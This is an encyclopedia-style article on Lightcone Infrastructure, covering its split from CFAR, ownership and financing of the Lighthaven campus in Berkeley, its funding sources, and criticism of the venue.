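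Lightcone reported that it had taken over research activities, including LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, that used to be a sponsored project of CFAR. It also began a workshop on using computer hardware to enforce rules on AI. From then on people could donate to Lightcone directly, and by its winter appeal it described itself as a registered charity.

The staff moved more slowly. Lightcone had only three employees of its own in 2024. Habryka and the others remained on CFAR's payroll, and CFAR invoiced Lightcone for their time. Habryka gave up his salary for most of the year, so CFAR billed only $3,000 for his work. CFAR's conflict-of-interest rules still covered most of the team. Habryka was Lightcone's only board member during the handover because the other two directors did not join until January 2025.

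Lightcone now acts as a fiscal sponsor itself. In 2025 it handled about $1 million in donations for other projects without charging a fee.

### Who owns the campus

The hotel did not move to the new charity along with the websites, at least not in 2024. Critics have pointed out that CFAR seemed to own Lighthaven according to its tax returns, which largely support them, and found it odd that Habryka talked of selling the campus if Lightcone closed.

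In its tax return for 2022, CFAR stated that it had acquired the Rose Garden Inn to expand its research centre. It valued its land, buildings and equipment at $21.4 million, nearly all of which was land and buildings. Lightcone Rose Garden LLC holds the property, and Protos names CFAR as its owner. An LLC with a single owner normally counts as part of that owner for federal tax, which explains why the hotel appears in CFAR's accounts.

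ProPublica shows similar totals for 2023 and $457,253 in rental income, up from $19,000 in 2022. According to Lucidodata, another site that summarises charities' filings, CFAR still had $23 million in assets in 2024. That is far more than it could need for workshops.

| Year | CFAR's assets | CFAR's liabilities | Evidence about the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.4 million | $1.2 million | Before the purchase |
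| 2022 | $26.1 million | $21.4 million | CFAR reports buying the inn |
| 2023 | $28.0 million | $23.6 million | Rental income rises sharply |
| 2024 | $23 million | – | Lightcone reports no land or buildings |

Lightcone's own return for 2024, as shown on Siviq, supports this. It reports no land, buildings or wholly owned company, and lists $158,765 paid to Lightcone Rose Garden LLC as a grant to another organisation. It also reports only $5,000 in income from services, although Lighthaven earned around $1.8 million that year. The campus's income must have gone to the property company, and so most likely appeared in CFAR's accounts.

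CFAR may have transferred the company to Lightcone since then. In December 2025 Habryka presented the company's income and costs as part of Lightcone's finances, and wrote that Lightcone would start to sell Lighthaven if it had to shut down. He may have done so because a transfer had taken place, or because Lightcone had always run the campus and CFAR owned it only on paper.

A lender has a prior claim on the building, whoever owns the company. The purchase cost $16.5 million and the renovation about $6 million, and one item of $20.9 million made up nearly all of CFAR's liabilities at the end of 2022. This item is probably the loan for the hotel, since Lightcone Infrastructure pays $1 million a year in interest on its mortgage, about 5% of that sum. Lightcone's appeal does not name the lender, which is linked to Tallinn. The lender let Lightcone postpone the payment due in November 2024 until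 March 2025. Habryka warned donors that missing the payments altogether would lead to "something close to bankruptcy". Lightcone also said it owned a neighbouring building, worth about $1 million, without a mortgage, but its charity reported no property in 2024, so the legal owner was probably CFAR or one of its companies.

### CFAR after the separation

CFAR's teaching had shrunk long before Lightcone left. Its income from services, which had been mainly workshop fees, fell from $484,000 in 2020 to about $26,000 in 2021 and $12,552 in 2023, according to ProPublica. The pandemic explains the first drop but not why fees stayed so low. CFAR's total revenue nevertheless rose from $2.3 million to $9.1 million over the same three years, because of Lightcone.

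CFAR still had revenue of $6.3 million in 2024. Its mission statement for that year, as reproduced by Lucidodata, listed physical research centres and online research forums among its methods, a description that fits Lighthaven and LessWrong better than workshops. Siviq's profile of CFAR gives its address as 2740 Telegraph Avenue, the Lighthaven campus.

When Mowshowitz recommended Lightcone to donors, he disclosed that he sat on the board of CFAR, which used to be Lightcone's umbrella organisation and "still has some lingering ties" to it. He did not list the ties, but the most likely ones are the hotel company, the shared address and whatever remained of the payroll arrangement. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, who signed CFAR's amended return as finance lead, was also in charge of Lightcone's books in 2024. None of these ties gives CFAR a vote at Lightcone, and nobody on CFAR's 2023 board is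 among Lightcone's three directors. But if CFAR still owns the hotel company, Lightcone would need CFAR's consent to sell the campus.

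## Lighthaven and the Berkeley rationalist community

When Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn in 2022, it planned to move an existing shared office into the building. Habryka closed the office instead, because he had come to doubt that the community around it was doing more good than harm. Lighthaven still relies on much of the same community for customers, speakers and donations.

### The Lightcone Offices

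The Lightcone Offices opened in August 2021 in a WeWork building. Three organisations concerned with AI (FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured) had their main offices there, alongside independent researchers and people from MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices at some point, including guests and partygoers.

Rent cost $70,000 a month, and food and drink about $35,000. For five or six months Lightcone also rented a second floor, which doubled the rent and brought the total for the whole period to nearly $3 million. A longer lease would have cut the rent by about a third, but Lightcone wanted to open within three weeks and find out whether people would use an office.

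*Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a 2023 discussion on the EA Forum, includes the messages in which Habryka and Pace explained the closure of the offices to members. Habryka wrote that the offices made sense only if the effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety researchers around him were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this for a while, and the collapse of FTX made him doubt it much more. He also suspected that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had brought dangerous AI closer.

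He feared the office had entrenched a social hierarchy, and regretted giving in to pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward. He thought effective altruism's recruiting had displaced much of the Bay Area's rationalist community. But he admitted he might partly just dislike seeing his social circle become more professional.

Pace's complaints were more practical. He said that members had put little effort into helping each other grow, and that few new projects had come from people who met there. When choosing members, he had relied heavily on their standing among effective altruists, which he no longer trusted. He named MIRI and CFAR among the projects that shared his values, and regretted that such projects had closed or gone without support while FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic drew on the community's resources. One commenter found this inconsistent, arguing that if concern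 about AI had mainly sped up its development, as Habryka and Pace feared, MIRI and CFAR deserved a large share of the blame. The objection to MIRI's record is fair, though Pace was praising its principles more than its results.

Before the offices closed on 24 March 2023, Pace interviewed the heads of the three organisations and 13 other members. He came away more hopeful because he learned of benefits he had not noticed. He imagined replacing the offices with something like an ongoing festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers, and Lighthaven turned out much like that.

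### The campus and its design

The inn, bought for $16.5 million, was badly run-down, with mould and water damage. Habryka later put the cost of the renovation at $7 million to $8 million instead of $6 million, but the higher figure included $1.2 million for the building next door. About $3.5 million of the renovation money came from the mortgage and around $3 million from SFF and Open Philanthropy. The campus has roughly 20,000 square feet indoors and 10,000 outdoors. *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a list of LessWrong posts about the organisation, gives 30 September 2023 as the date of the announcement that the campus was open for bookings.

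Habryka designed Lighthaven around conversations between two and six people. At an ordinary conference, people talk standing up in hallways, where a group can easily grow to 20 or more, with most people just listening. Lighthaven has many nooks, indoors and in the gardens, that seat about eight people at most, so larger groups tend to split up. The nooks are fairly private, but people can still find each other. Habryka took many of these ideas from the architect Christopher Alexander, whose book *A Pattern Language* is about buildings and shared spaces that people enjoy using.

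Customers seem to like Lighthaven. In its late 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure reported an average venue rating of 9.4 out of 10 from the conferences where it had managed to ask for one, and said that every annual conference held there wanted to return. These figures are good for a hotel converted by web developers, but they measure how pleasant the venue is and provide little evidence of whether it leads to better ideas.

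### Who uses Lighthaven

Outside organisations ran almost all of Lighthaven's events in 2025, while Lightcone provided the venue and some practical help. Lightcone counts more than 35 programmes and large events a year, with many thousands of attendees. The largest customer, MATS, paid around $1.2 million for five months, over a third of the year's revenue, but is now moving to its own building. Habryka still expected revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026. He thought MATS's departure would increase revenue in the long run because it paid less per day than almost any other customer, though Lighthaven probably could not complete the change within the year.

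In Habryka's account of the campus's income, no MIRI or CFAR programme brings in nearly as much as MATS. MIRI is most clearly present through Yudkowsky, who attends LessOnline, Lightcone's own annual conference for bloggers. LessOnline only just covered its costs in 2024. In 2025 it drew over 600 people and made between $50,000 and $100,000.

The other event Lightcone ran itself was Inkhaven, for which 41 writers lived on the campus during November 2025 and published a blog post every day. They paid $2,000 to $4,000 each, though about half needed financial help, and sponsors added around $75,000. Habryka estimated that Inkhaven still cost Lightcone about $50,000, mostly in lost income from other events. The campus hosted one large unrelated conference that month, but he thought Lightcone could have booked at least a few smaller events too without Inkhaven.

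A few researchers stay much longer. In late 2024 Lightcone listed John Wentworth, David Lorell, Adam Scholl, Aysja Johnson, Gene Smith and Ben Korpan as the people it supported permanently on the campus. Habryka wants many more. He compares weekend guests and visiting fellows to a river, and those who settle there to the sediment that builds up its shore. He once hoped to create an "FHI of the West", after Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. By December 2025 he was still interested in the idea but thought the name gave the wrong impression of it.

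### From reader to contributor

Habryka's main argument for combining a forum with a campus is that Lighthaven can help LessWrong readers become writers. People usually discover the community through a popular post, Scott Alexander's blog or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. A few of them eventually write something that attracts new readers. Habryka thinks this usually takes three to four years, during which they meet others in person, talk the ideas over with friends and work out what they think.

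He began to think this in 2021, when LessWrong users told the team in interviews that they most needed collaborators and detailed feedback, which new website features could not provide. The theory fits the experience of some people well, such as a donor who described having an idea in a Lighthaven nook, developing it with friends in one of the halls, and turning it into a first LessWrong post and then several conference talks. It fits Kokotajlo's experience less well, because he learned to think seriously about AI risk by posting on LessWrong while he was a philosophy student in North Carolina, where he had little success discussing the subject in person.

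Inkhaven participants wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that November. Their posts averaged 50 karma, against about 28 for everybody else's, and took 11 of the top 20 places. This is good evidence that a month at Lighthaven can produce a lot of writing that LessWrong users like. It is weaker evidence for Habryka's theory, because the participants had signed up to write and many already wrote well. People who live together for a month may also read and upvote each other's posts more than usual.

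Some of the evidence against the theory comes from Habryka himself, who wrote in October 2022 that many AI safety researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that several had done better after they left or kept their distance. He did not know whether their work had actually improved. The Lightcone Offices are another reason for doubt, since they brought hundreds of people together but, according to Pace, led to few new collaborations. Lighthaven may do better because most visitors come for a particular event and then go home.

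In late 2024, Habryka saw early signs of a lively intellectual community at Lighthaven but thought it would take another two or three years, until late 2026 or late 2027, to tell whether LessWrong had improved because of it.

### What the campus costs and earns

Lighthaven comes closer to paying for itself than Habryka expected when he bought it. In 2025 it spent about $3.6 million, including $1 million in interest, and earned $3.2 million. Donations covered the remaining $400,000.

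| | 2024 | 2025, forecast | 2025, result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Interest | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Revenue | $1.8 million | $2.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Shortfall | $0.8 million | None | $0.4 million |

Revenue in 2025 was $600,000 above forecast, but running costs were $1 million above it. Those costs included about $300,000 in property tax, from which Lightcone has applied for an exemption. If the application succeeds, the tax office will refund what Lightcone has paid in the meantime, and Lighthaven will have nearly broken even for the year.

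Organisations that already had a relationship with Lightcone could negotiate a price halfway between the most they said they would pay and Lightcone's estimate of the extra cost of hosting the event. If an event cost Lightcone $100,000 and was worth $200,000 to the organiser, the price was $150,000 and each side gained $50,000. On average, organisers valued their events at about twice the cost, as in this example, so Habryka reckons that every $3 of revenue represents $4 of value to the customer. On that basis, Lighthaven's events in 2025 were worth about $4.1 million, more than the campus cost to run.

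The estimate could easily be too low, because an organiser saves money by naming a low figure. It also assumes that customers who never negotiated in this way value the campus as highly as those who did. Even if the estimate is right, it should persuade only donors who think the customers' work is worth supporting. One LessWrong user thought the arrangement was too generous for a charity struggling to survive, and suggested charging regular customers nearly the most they would pay.

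### How personal ties affect funding

Lightcone's connections help it find customers but make it harder to get grants. Historically, about half of the people SFF chose to recommend grants could not recommend any for Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. SFF applies this rule strictly, and Habryka says it substantially reduces how much Lightcone receives.

Lightcone also helped build the system that SFF uses to decide on grants, and Habryka spent 10% to 20% of his time over five years helping to run the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker. Because of his role there, Lightcone for years did not apply to that fund or its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave Lightcone a grant in 2025, but Habryka thought its new managers would worry more about their reputation and be unlikely to give another.

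Open Philanthropy, by contrast, withdrew because its main donor, Good Ventures, decided to stop funding rationalist community building. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Habryka, this rules out any organisation that does even a little community building, however good its other work. He attributes the decision to concern for Moskovitz's reputation, and says that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still think LessWrong is well worth funding.

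Open Philanthropy had begun to treat LessWrong differently from Lightcone's other projects before then. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) describes two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years, with $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy later said that Good Ventures made its decision before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue, and that he did not know what Open Philanthropy would have chosen. Reputation may explain why all the money stopped, but Open Philanthropy might have stopped funding Lighthaven anyway.

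Individuals now provide most of Lightcone's donations. In 2023 the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, and Alexander gave $100,000. Habryka lists Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, Mowshowitz of CFAR's board, and Kokotajlo among the well-informed people who have donated or strongly recommended donating. Their support is a sign of goodwill between the organisations, but most of them are too close to Lightcone to be independent judges of it.

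Some donors treat their gifts almost as membership dues. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave $3,000 because he had benefited from LessWrong and wanted to pay his fair share, but he thought that money beyond what Lightcone needed to avoid major cuts would probably do more good elsewhere. Lightcone encourages the feeling of belonging by offering a plaque on the campus to donors who give more than $2,000 and the right to name a room or gazebo to those who give more than $20,000.

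Donations to Lightcone Infrastructure nearly stopped after its winter 2025 campaign. In August 2026 its donation page showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, only $1,200 more than an earlier count. The last appeal began on 13 December 2025, so the next one may not have started yet.

In 2026 Lightcone gained a new source of income when it launched Lightcone Commons, a service through which donors can compare applications, follow the advice of paid evaluators and share the cost of a grant. Donors pay 3% of each grant to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators. Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he expected the round to distribute around $20 million. Lightcone's full fee on that amount would be $600,000, more than Lighthaven's shortfall in 2025, although the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, promises lower rates to the largest donors. The service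 has since decided the first round's grants. The fees make Lightcone less dependent on gifts, but they still come from donors whom Lightcone and its evaluators know how to reach.

### Criticism of the venue

*The Guardian* reported in 2024 on the speakers at events on the campus. Protos drew on that reporting for the article about the FTX claim, and its headline described the venue as "right-wing", in quotation marks. Since outside groups run nearly all the events, a list of speakers is better evidence about those groups than about Lightcone's views. But Lightcone chooses its customers, and some of its supporters think it should choose more carefully.

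Mikhail Samin, a former donor, wrote in *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025) that he knew people who had given money to save Lighthaven because they thought it existed to help humanity survive. According to Samin, they accepted that Lightcone would sometimes rent it out to pay the bills, but would not have donated if they had known that it was closer to an ordinary business, open even to customers whose work ran against Lightcone's stated goals. He pointed to Lighthaven's website, which describes the campus as "dedicated" to events that help people think better and improve humanity's long-term future.

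Lightcone has been fairly open about renting out the campus. It mentioned "occasional open bookings" in its 2024 appeal, and it describes its projects as "opinionatedly neutral" infrastructure for people who strongly disagree with each other. Rent from any customer also reduces the amount donors have to cover. But these points don't fully answer Samin. A donor could accept open bookings and still expect them to exclude people working against the cause, and the website's wording encourages that expectation.

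Samin also argued that running LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends. This is true of the servers and software, for which Lightcone budgeted $120,000 in 2025. Most of the rest is $1.4 million for six staff who also work on other projects. Habryka says he pays them about 70% of what they could earn in industry. LessWrong could run on less money, but with fewer people to moderate it and develop new features.

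Samin also accuses Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals. Habryka's own appeal for donations that December included a collection of outside opinions, among them Samin's advice not to donate. The collection also quotes Kokotajlo, who wrote in late 2024 that Lightcone's standards of honesty were perhaps the highest in the field. He joined its board shortly afterwards.

Other supporters like one half of Lightcone much more than the other. One wanted Lightcone to split into two or three organisations so that they could recommend Lighthaven without reservation. This supporter suspected that LessWrong draws writers away from independent blogs, and that its voting system, which gives some users' votes more weight, encourages groupthink. Another called LessWrong a clear success but thought extra features might make it worse, and preferred to pay for more space at Lighthaven. That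 person became more optimistic about LessWrong after Habryka explained the plans in more detail.

A formal split would be fairly easy, since Lightcone already keeps separate accounts for the campus. Dividing the work would be harder, because the same small team runs the campus and does Lightcone's other work, and Inkhaven needed both the campus and Lightcone's experience with online publishing. Lighthaven would also have to find its own donors in any year it lost money.

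Press coverage in 2026 has focused less on how Lightcone is organised. In *Public hands*, an essay for the *Oakland Review of Books*, Thornton (2026) describes an evening at Lighthaven for people afraid that AI would kill them. The essay is mocking and dwells on the gluten-free pizza and expensive espresso machine. Thornton's main criticism is that most of the guests made their living from AI in some way, and that the panellists discussed its misbehaviour like proud parents of a naughty child. The moderator kept referring to a crowd of 500, which Thornton put at about 70. When the moderator asked sceptics to raise their hands, Thornton and a friend did, and a panellist led them to another room. Thornton took this as a way of removing dissenters, though it may have been meant as a separate discussion for them.

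The essay covers one evening, hosted by a separate group campaigning for a pause in AI development. Thornton still saw it as an event run by "rationalists" and Lighthaven as their home. Lightcone is likely to get some of the blame and credit for what its customers do there.
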